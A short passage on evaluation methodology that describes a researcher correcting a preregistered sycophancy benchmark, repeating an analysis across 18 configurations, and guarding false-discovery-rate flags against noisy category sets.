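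Plans still need to allow corrections. Gringras discovered that one registered benchmark, intended to measure sycophancy, didn't measure it, and added a replacement in a public addendum. Gringras also lists the other departures from the plan and repeats the main analysis under 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unreadable answers. The harm from map-reduce was significant in all 18. A developer could likewise repeat the fdr analysis with different central intervals and with groups of categories left out, and publish how often each flag remains.

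A fixed rule doesn't help if the category set was noisy from the start. To guard against this, the developer can cap σ0 at a value the controls support and require human labels before anyone uses a wider null to clear a category. When adding categories to the evaluation, the developer can also report the old set with its own null for at least one more release.
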